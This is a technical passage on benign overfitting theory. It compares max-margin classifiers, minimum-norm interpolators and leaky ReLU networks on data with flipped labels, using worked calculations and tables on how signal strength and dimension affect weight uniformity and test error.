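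The excess error falls much more slowly than with clusters, where it is exponentially small. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues, 2025) relates the two models in the Gaussian case. The points with each correct label form a cloud, and the two clouds have centres on opposite sides of the origin, each at a squared distance of 2v_1/π, or about 0.64v_1. The strong feature also varies within each cloud, with variance 0.36v_1, so some new points always lie close to the boundary, where even a little noise can change the prediction.

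For Gaussian features, Muthukumar and colleagues derived an exact formula. Let S be the change in a classifier's output when the strong feature increases by one standard deviation, and let N be the standard deviation of the output due to all the other features. They call these survival and contamination. If S is positive, the error on correct labels is

(1/π) · arctan(N/S).

When N/S is small, the error is about N/(πS), so halving the noise only halves the error. The formula has no logarithm, so the logarithm in Theorem 4.2 comes from the more general proof.

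### The Gaussian example

In Frei and colleagues' example, the features are Gaussian, the first with variance d^ρ and the rest with variance 1. If ρ is between ½ and 1, the total variance is about d and the root of the sum of squared variances is about d^ρ. Their ratio, √d₂, is about d^(1−ρ), so the data are nearly orthogonal if d is at least of order n^(1/(1−ρ)), up to logarithms. The bound on the excess error is of order √d/d^ρ = d^(½−ρ), also up to logarithms.

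For ρ = 0.75, the dimension d must be of order n⁴, and the excess error falls like d^(−1/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, about ten training points require 10⁴ dimensions and give an excess error of 0.1, while about a hundred require 10⁸ dimensions and give 0.01.

Other values of ρ make one requirement easier and the other harder:

| ρ | Dimension needed for n points | Bound on excess error | Dimension at which the bound is 0.1 |
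|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | n^2.5 | d^(−0.1) | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.75 | n⁴ | d^(−0.25) | 10⁴ |
| 0.9 | n¹⁰ | d^(−0.4) | 316 |

With ρ = 0.9, the bound is already 0.1 in 316 dimensions, but a sample of ten points needs 10¹⁰ dimensions to be nearly orthogonal.

### A stronger signal makes the weights less equal

The strong feature helps prediction, but every training point has it, so it also adds to their inner products. If v_1 grows while everything else stays fixed, √d₂ falls towards 1 and the theorem stops applying. For weak features of variance 1, the error bound requires v_1 to be well above √d, and near-orthogonality requires it to be well below d/(n log n). Both conditions can hold only if d is much larger than n² log² n.

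The next table gives estimates for 100 training points, exactly ten of which have flipped labels, and 10⁸ Gaussian features, all with variance 1 except the first.

| v_1 | p | Largest ÷ smallest weight in the max-margin classifier | Errors of the plain average on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1.005 | 49.98% |
| 10⁴ | 14 | 1.03 | 4.9% |
| 10⁵ | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5% |
| 10⁶ | 0.14 | about 11 | 0.05% |
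| 10⁷ | 0.009 | some weights are zero | 0.005% |

The weights are most uniform in the first row, where the classifier is no better than chance. From there, the error falls as the weights become less uniform.

The row with v_1 = 10⁶ is the case ρ = 0.75 with d exactly n⁴. The asymptotic statement omits constants that matter a great deal here. The largest inner product is typically six or seven times v_1, so p is only 0.14, and reaching p = 3 with a hundred points would take more than 10¹³ dimensions.

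A short calculation shows where the unequal weights come from. Let D be the total variance of the weak features, and let b_i be the strong feature of point i in standard deviations. If the weak parts of the training points are perpendicular and every margin is 1, then

λ_i = (1 − S y_i b_i)/D.

The strong feature supplies S y_i b_i of the margin, and the point's own weight has to supply the rest. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, S is about 0.64 · nv_1/(D + nv_1), which is 0.32 for v_1 = 10⁶. For a correctly labelled point 2.7 standard deviations from the boundary, the strong feature supplies 0.86 of the margin and the point's own weight supplies the other 0.14. For a flipped point at 1.9 standard deviations, the strong feature contributes −0.6, so the point's own weight has to supply 1.6.

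With a weight ratio of 11, the limit 1/(1 + τ) is about 8 per cent, so uniformity no longer guarantees that the classifier can tolerate ten flipped labels out of a hundred. The max-margin classifier still misclassifies only about 0.08 per cent of new points, judged by their correct labels. The plain average does slightly better, but it typically fails to fit the one or two flipped labels whose strong feature is furthest from zero. In this model, uniform weights are therefore sufficient but not necessary for accuracy on new points.

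### The route through the interpolator

Muthukumar and colleagues reached a similar result without bounding the weights. They calculated survival and contamination for the minimum-norm interpolator, then looked for conditions that make it equal to the max-margin classifier. For one strong feature and weak features of variance close to 1, they proved that the interpolator's error on correct labels tends to zero if v_1 grows faster than √(d/n) by some power of n, and to one half if it grows more slowly by some power of n. Flipped labels multiply the survival by 1 − 2η, which doesn't change the threshold.

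Theorem 4.2 instead requires v_1 to exceed √d, which is larger by a factor of √n. With d = n⁴, the interpolator's threshold is ρ = 3/8, but the theorem requires ρ above ½. The difference arises because the proof, like Chatterji and Long's, treats the points' noise vectors as if they were all parallel. When the weak features have equal variances and the data are nearly orthogonal, this overstates the noise by a factor of about √n. This is why the plain average has an error rate of only 4.9 per cent at v_1 = 10⁴ in the table, even though √d/v_1 is 1 there and the bound is useless.

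When the weak features have very unequal variances, the theorem can't improve by this factor for every τ-uniform classifier. Such a classifier could give larger weights to the points where the second feature happens to agree with the label, and the noise from that feature would then grow in proportion to n, as the signal does.

Muthukumar and colleagues needed every training point to be a support vector in order to apply their result to the max-margin classifier. Their condition for this is that d^(1−ρ) grows faster than n^(3/2), which means d above n⁶ when ρ = 0.75. Hsu and colleagues later lowered the requirement on d^(1−ρ) to about n log n. For the same ρ, this lowers d to about n⁴, the same order as in the near-orthogonality argument.

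For Gaussian features of equal variance, the two requirements differed by a factor of n, partly because the interference from different points mostly cancels. When a strong feature determines the label, the correctly labelled points all push a given point towards its correct class, so the interference adds up. The bound on the inner products then indicates fairly accurately how unequal the weights are.

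The sharp error threshold is proved only for the interpolator, not for other ways of weighting the training points. Theorem 4.2 gives a weaker bound, but it covers all nearly uniform weightings and therefore also leaky ReLU networks, which don't minimise the norm of a linear classifier.

Survival also explains why uniform weights can work for classification but fail for regression, which aims to predict the strong feature's value and not just its sign. If nv_1 is much smaller than D, the weights are nearly equal and S is close to zero. Outputs at new points are then far too small, but they usually have the right sign because N is smaller still. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that the interpolator's regression error tends to zero only if v_1 grows faster than d/n, and near-orthogonality fails when v_1 grows that fast.

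In that range the interpolator still classifies well, but it is no longer the max-margin classifier. Some correctly labelled points get a margin above 1 from the strong feature alone, so their multipliers are zero. Shamir showed in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) that, in the high-dimensional limit, the max-margin classifier then minimises a squared hinge loss, which penalises only margins below 1.

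## Strong signals and fewer dimensions

For two opposite clusters, the near-orthogonality proofs require d to be large compared with n‖μ‖², which limits how strong the signal can be. When the signal is stronger than that, wrong labels make the weights of the max-margin classifier very unequal, but the test error can stay low.

### Unequal weights, accurate predictions

The following calculation uses an idealised version of the two-cluster model. The noise vectors z_i are exactly perpendicular to one another and to μ, and each has squared length d. A share η of the labels is wrong. Let A be the total weight of the correctly labelled ("clean") points minus the total weight of the flipped ones, so that

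w = Aμ + Σ λ_i y_i z_i.

If every margin equals 1, then

λ_i d + A‖μ‖² = 1 for clean points,

λ_i d − A‖μ‖² = 1 for flipped points.

Adding up the clean equations and subtracting the flipped ones gives A(d + n‖μ‖²) = n(1 − 2η). With s = n‖μ‖²/(d + n‖μ‖²), which lies between 0 and 1, this means that A‖μ‖² = s(1 − 2η). The weights are therefore

[1 − s(1 − 2η)]/d for clean points and [1 + s(1 − 2η)]/d for flipped points.

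Both are positive, so this is the max-margin classifier. Hashimoto and colleagues derived equivalent formulas for the two groups' shares of the total weight.

All the weights are equal when no labels are wrong, however strong the signal is. When some labels are flipped, the ratio of flipped to clean weights rises from 1 towards (1 − η)/η as the signal grows. The ratio never reaches this limit, where the signal would cancel and A would be zero. If A were zero, the two equations would give every point the same weight, and the clean majority would then make A positive.

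At a new point, the signal contributes A‖μ‖² and the noise has standard deviation ‖w‖, where

‖w‖² = Σ λ_i = n[1 − s(1 − 2η)²]/d.

The table shows the results for n = 100, d = 10,000 and η = 0.1, with the plain average Σ y_i x_i for comparison.

| ‖μ‖² | Flipped ÷ clean weight | Max-margin: signal in standard deviations | Plain average: signal in standard deviations | Does the average fit the flipped labels? |
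|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 100 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 29 | No |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 13.1 | 99 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 9.0 | 13.3 | 1,000 | No |

At ‖μ‖² = 10,000, the training points are at angles of 60 or 120 degrees to one another, and p is only 0.02. A point with a flipped label has 8.6 times the weight of a clean one, yet the classifier predicts the correct labels of new points with almost no errors.

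The plain average does even better on new points, but it no longer fits the wrong labels. In this model, no classifier with uniform weights can do both. To fit a flipped label, the point's own noise has to outweigh the signal, so λ_i d must exceed A‖μ‖². Averaging this over the flipped points shows that their average weight must be more than

n(1 − η)‖μ‖²/(d + nη‖μ‖²)

times the average clean weight, which is 8.2 times in the example. It must also be less than 9 times, or the signal would cancel or reverse. Every weighted sum that fits all the labels and still uses the signal correctly falls in this narrow range.

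Real Gaussian noise vectors are only nearly perpendicular, which makes the weights even less equal. In the example, the remaining interference typically changes a margin by about 0.06. A clean point's own weight supplies only 0.21 of its margin, so clean weights vary by about 30 per cent. By this estimate, the largest weight in a typical sample is around 30 times the smallest. The worst-case limit 1/(1 + τ) would allow only about 3 per cent of labels to be wrong, but the classifier tolerates 10 per cent.

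By the same estimate, every point remains a support vector under a strong signal only if d is above roughly 2n log n · (1 − η)/η. Below that, clean points start to lose all their weight. In the example, this threshold is about 8,300, nine times the threshold for Gaussian inputs without a signal.

### Proofs for strong signals

Earlier proofs of benign overfitting with flipped labels covered only weak signals. Hashimoto and colleagues extended them to strong ones. For noise of equal variance in all directions, their bound on the error above η is proportional to

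ηn/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴),

with a further factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². The last term dominates while n‖μ‖² is below d. For much stronger signals the first term takes over, and since it doesn't contain μ, the bound stops improving. The table levels off at 13.3 standard deviations for the same reason. Hashimoto and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the same three terms, so the plateau is a property of the max-margin classifier and not of their proof.

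After each point is multiplied by its label, the clean points lie around μ and the flipped ones around −μ. The classifier has to put both groups on the same side of its boundary, so it turns away from μ as they move apart. In the example, its angle to μ is 61 degrees at ‖μ‖² = 100 and 89 degrees at ‖μ‖² = 1,000,000. The small component along μ is still enough because it multiplies a very large signal.

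These results no longer require the inputs to be nearly orthogonal, but they still require this of the noise vectors. With sub-Gaussian noise of equal variance, d must still be at least of order n²/η². This bound depends on η because, under a strong signal, the weights of clean points shrink roughly in proportion to η, and even slight interference can then push them to zero. An intercept adds to the interference because it gives all the noise vectors the same constant coordinate. With flipped labels, *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* therefore requires the total noise variance to be at least of order n^(3/2)/η, times a further power of n that depends on how much the lengths of the noise vectors vary. The paper acknowledges that this may be more than necessary.

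When the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, unequal weights can be an advantage. Tsigler and colleagues studied the minimum-norm interpolator for two clusters whose noise has a few strong directions and many weak ones. With correct labels and a large enough signal, the interpolator behaves like

(Σ + (D/n)I)⁻¹μ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, I is the identity matrix and D is the total variance of the weak directions. It therefore reduces the component of μ along a direction of variance v by a factor of 1 + nv/D. The best linear classifier, Σ⁻¹μ, likewise relies less on noisy directions. The plain average makes no such correction. A ridge penalty makes the weights more equal, and Tsigler and colleagues show that it can raise the error by weakening the correction. With correct labels, they found no substantial benefit from increasing the penalty once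 the weak directions are numerous enough.

### The weight as a shortfall

A more general formula for the weights comes from Shamir's *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*. Each input there has a fixed number of strong features, with almost any distribution, and a large number of weak features whose vectors are nearly perpendicular between points. Suppose first that they are exactly perpendicular, and fix the classifier's weights v on the strong features. If these give point i a margin of m_i, the weak features have to supply the shortfall, max(0, 1 − m_i). The shortest way to do so is to give the point the weight

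λ_i = max(0, 1 − m_i)/‖u_i‖²,

where u_i is the weak part of x_i. The squared length of the whole classifier is then

‖v‖² + Σ max(0, 1 − m_i)²/‖u_i‖².

The max-margin classifier minimises this sum over v. Its second term is a squared hinge loss in which points with longer weak parts count for less. For the two idealised clusters, the minimum is at m_i = s(1 − 2η) for clean points and −s(1 − 2η) for flipped ones, which gives the same weights as before.

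Shamir proved that this description becomes exact in the limit when d grows fast enough compared with n. The weak features then have no effect on predictions at new points, so overfitting is benign if minimising the squared hinge loss on the strong features produces a good classifier. Unlike most earlier proofs, this one doesn't require every training point to be a support vector.

In fact, nearly half the points can have zero weight. Suppose there is one strong feature, equal to the correct label times 1 or 4 with equal probability, and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. If all the weak parts have equal length, the loss is smallest at v = 0.39. The relative weights follow from the shortfalls:

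| Size of strong feature | Clean weight | Flipped weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.56 |

The clean points with the larger feature make up 47.5 per cent of the training set. That feature alone gives them a margin of 1.56, so removing them would not change the classifier. No finite τ describes these weights, but v is positive, so in the limit the classifier predicts every correct label.

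Nearly uniform weights, however, can come with a substantial error. Consider two strong features which, after multiplication by the correct label, equal (10, 0) for 45 per cent of points, (1, 3) for another 45 per cent and (1, −1) for the remaining 10 per cent. The first feature alone can classify every point. With 40 per cent of labels flipped and weak parts of equal length, the loss is smallest at v = (0.021, 0.054). In the third group, the output times the correct label is then −0.033, so the classifier gets every new point in that group wrong, even though the largest training weight is only 1.5 times the smallest.

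The plain average would classify all three groups correctly. This small difference in weights matters because the strong features of the clean and flipped points nearly cancel in the max-margin classifier, and the remainder depends on exactly how the weights differ. In the nearly orthogonal models, this cancellation does not occur as long as η is below the limit set by τ.

Shamir also proved that overfitting is benign below some positive noise rate for any bounded distribution of strong features that a linear classifier can separate with a margin. The rate depends on the distribution. It is about 0.9 per cent in the example with three groups, while for some more symmetric distributions overfitting is benign at any noise rate below one half.

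### Dimensions proportional to the sample size

Karhadkar and colleagues proved a theorem for leaky ReLU networks that requires d to be only of order n, instead of n² log n. They trained the first layer with the hinge loss and showed that gradient descent approximately maximises the margin, meaning that it gives every training point a margin of at least 1 with weights whose norm is at most a constant times the smallest possible.

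The proof resembles the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers. For a linear classifier that starts at w = 0 and is trained with step size h, each step adds h·y_i x_i to w for every point whose margin is still below 1. Let N be the total number of such additions and ŵ the max-margin classifier.

Each addition raises ⟨w, ŵ⟩ by at least h, because ŵ gives every point a margin of at least 1. It also raises ‖w‖² by at most 3h, provided that h is at most 1/(n · max‖x_i‖²). Therefore

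hN ≤ ⟨w, ŵ⟩ ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ŵ‖ ≤ √(3hN) ‖ŵ‖.

It follows that N is at most 3‖ŵ‖²/h, so training stops after finitely many steps. It also follows that the final w is at most three times as long as ŵ. For a network with 2m neurons and slope γ, the corresponding bound on the length of the weights is a constant times ‖ŵ‖/(γ√m). This bound holds for any linearly separable training set if the initial weights and step size are small enough.

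The data consist of two opposite Gaussian clusters with inputs of length about 1, of which a share S of the squared length is signal. For a fixed slope γ, the theorems give two conditions, both of which assume that d is at least a constant times n:

| Signal share S | Fit to training labels | Error on correct labels of new points |
|---|---|---|
| At least C/n, with a small enough share of wrong labels | All | At most ε, if d is at least Cn log(1/ε) |
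| At most c/d | All | At least 1/8 |

Overfitting is benign in the first row and harmful in the second. In the first row, the tolerable share of wrong labels shrinks like γ², and the required signal and dimension both grow like 1/γ².

The argument for the first row compares two ways of fitting the clean points. A classifier that uses the signal for the clean majority and memorises only the k flipped points needs a length of order √(1/S + k). Without the signal, it would have to memorise nearly all n points, which needs a length of order √n. If k and 1/S are small enough compared with n, the second length is too large even for an approximate margin maximiser, so the classifier has to use the signal, whatever weights the individual points have. Its noise part has a length of at most order √n, and a new point's noise spreads over d directions, so the signal is at least of order √(d/n) standard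 deviations.

The proof needs only that the matrix of noise vectors neither stretches nor shrinks any combination of them by more than a constant factor, which holds for Gaussian noise once d is a large enough multiple of n. It doesn't require pairs of noise vectors to be nearly perpendicular.

If the noise is rescaled to variance 1 in each direction, S corresponds to ‖μ‖² of about Sd. The condition in the first row then becomes that ‖μ‖² is at least of order d/n. This is the strong-signal regime, where the idealised calculation gives flipped points much larger weights than clean ones. These theorems are therefore good evidence that low test error doesn't depend on uniform weights.

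These results leave a wide gap, though. For n = 100 and d = 10,000, the result on benign overfitting applies when ‖μ‖² is above some multiple of 100, and the result on harmful overfitting applies when ‖μ‖² is below some constant. In the idealised formula, the change occurs at about √(d/n), or 10.

With the ordinary ReLU, by contrast, George and colleagues' network could not fit the flipped labels at all when the signal share was well above 1/n.

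### Networks on clusters with correct labels

Hashimoto's proof that gradient descent on leaky ReLU networks converges in direction does not require an upper limit on the signal. The training labels are all correct, so "benign overfitting" here means fitting them perfectly with low test error.

If the signal is strong enough, the vectors y_i x_i all have non-negative inner products with one another, so an update for one point never pushes a neuron towards the wrong sign on another. If the initial weights are also small compared with the step size, every neuron has the right sign on every training point after one step and keeps it. From then on the network is a linear classifier on the extended inputs described earlier, so its direction converges and its loss falls like 1/t. A point with a flipped label would break this argument, because its y_i x_i contains −μ and has negative inner products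 with the others.

For sub-Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the test error of the limiting network is at most

exp(−c · n‖μ‖⁴/(‖Σ‖(n‖μ‖² + tr Σ))),

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction and tr Σ is the total variance. The exponent changes character near n‖μ‖² = tr Σ. Below that point it is proportional to n‖μ‖⁴/tr Σ, so more training data reduce the error bound. Above it, the exponent is proportional to ‖μ‖² and the sample size hardly matters.

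For Gaussian noise of equal variance, Hashimoto proved matching upper and lower bounds, up to constants, on the signal in standard deviations. It is of order

√n‖μ‖²/√(d + n‖μ‖²).

The idealised calculation gives exactly this expression for η = 0. Under a strong signal, the expression is close to ‖μ‖, the best any classifier can do. If it stays bounded, the test error doesn't tend to zero, even though training converges. At ‖μ‖² = 10,000 in the earlier example, the expression is 99.5, whereas the linear max-margin classifier reaches 13.1 when a tenth of the labels are wrong. Hashimoto likewise expects wrong labels to change the results substantially when the signal is strong, but not when it is weak.

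In this theorem, a strong signal does not reduce the number of dimensions required. For sub-Gaussian noise of equal variance, the strong-signal regime requires d to be at least of order n^(5/4)‖μ‖^(3/2) and at most of order ‖μ‖⁴/n. Both conditions can hold only if d is at least of order n^2.6. The theorem also covers heavy-tailed noise whose entries have a bounded moment of some order above 2, but the requirements are stricter and the error bound is proportional to 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴), with no exponential. With bounded fourth moments, for example, the weak-signal result needs d to be at least of order n⁴.

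In the strong-signal regime, the numbers of positive and negative neurons must also be similar enough. Hashimoto requires the average squared slope to exceed γ at the training points of both classes, which holds exactly when the larger group makes up less than 1/(1 + γ) of the neurons. This limit is 67 per cent for γ = 0.5 and 53 per cent for γ = 0.9. With 512 randomly signed neurons and γ = 0.9, the larger group would exceed the limit about 23 per cent of the time.

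If the condition fails, the limiting network is no longer the minimum-norm interpolator on the extended inputs. In the idealised model with classes of equal size, a strong enough signal then makes the multipliers of one class all zero. For example, if 90 per cent of the neurons are positive, γ = 0.5, and n = 100 and d = 10,000 as before, the negative points alone determine the boundary once ‖μ‖² exceeds about 370, and the positive points all have margins above 1.

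This hardly affects the predictions. Since the clusters lie at μ and −μ, the negative points reveal the direction of μ just as well as the positive ones do. At ‖μ‖² = 10,000, the signal at a new point falls from 99.5 to 99.0 standard deviations. The condition on the neuron counts therefore seems to matter for the proof but not for the test error, at least in this model.

### From one dimension to many

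In very low dimensions, wrong training labels cause lasting errors. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir studied two-layer ReLU networks on a task where the correct label is always +1 and a share η of the training labels is flipped to −1. They call overfitting "tempered" if the error measured against correct labels settles between zero and one half, and "catastrophic" if it tends to one half.

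For inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, overfitting is tempered. With enough data, the error at any KKT point of the margin problem lies between constant multiples of η⁵ and √η. If the KKT point is also a local optimum, the error is proportional to η. The output then rises in a straight line from −1 at an isolated flipped point to +1 at the next clean one, so the network misclassifies half of the gap. More data shorten the gaps but add flipped points in proportion, so the total error doesn't shrink.

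On a sphere in high dimension, the error on correct labels instead falls exponentially with d. This result requires η below a constant, d at least of order n² up to logarithms, and a network whose margin is within a certain factor of the largest possible. Kornowski and colleagues also proved a version for every KKT point when the output weights are fixed, but it requires η at most of order 1/m² and d at least of order n⁴m⁴, where m is the number of neurons.

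The networks in these theorems have bias terms, which act as a strong signal. A network without them would have to memorise each clean point separately to fit it. Because of the biases, the network has to memorise only the flipped points, which takes much smaller weights if η is small.

For example, the intercept in a linear classifier acts as an extra feature that equals 1 at every training point. If the inputs have length 1 and we treat them as perpendicular, the earlier formula applies with s = n/(n + 1). With 500 points and η = 0.1, each flipped point has 8.9 times the weight of a clean one. In 10,000 dimensions, the signal at a new point is still about 6 standard deviations. At η = 0.4, the signal is only 0.9 standard deviations, so about 18 per cent of new points are misclassified, even though each flipped point has only 1.5 times the weight of a clean one.

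Without bias terms, a network with two neurons misclassifies at least half of the new points if any training label is −1. One neuron must then have a negative output weight, and the other is inactive on half of the sphere. Wider networks without bias terms can do better, but their error is at least 1/(2m).

Kornowski and colleagues also trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 500 or 2,000 points in 1,000 to 10,000 dimensions. As d grew relative to n, the error on correct labels changed gradually from roughly proportional to η to nearly zero. The error stayed well above zero at noise rates close to one half, even in 10,000 dimensions. With 500 points, changing the width from 50 to 3,000 neurons made little difference, and three-layer networks gave similar results.
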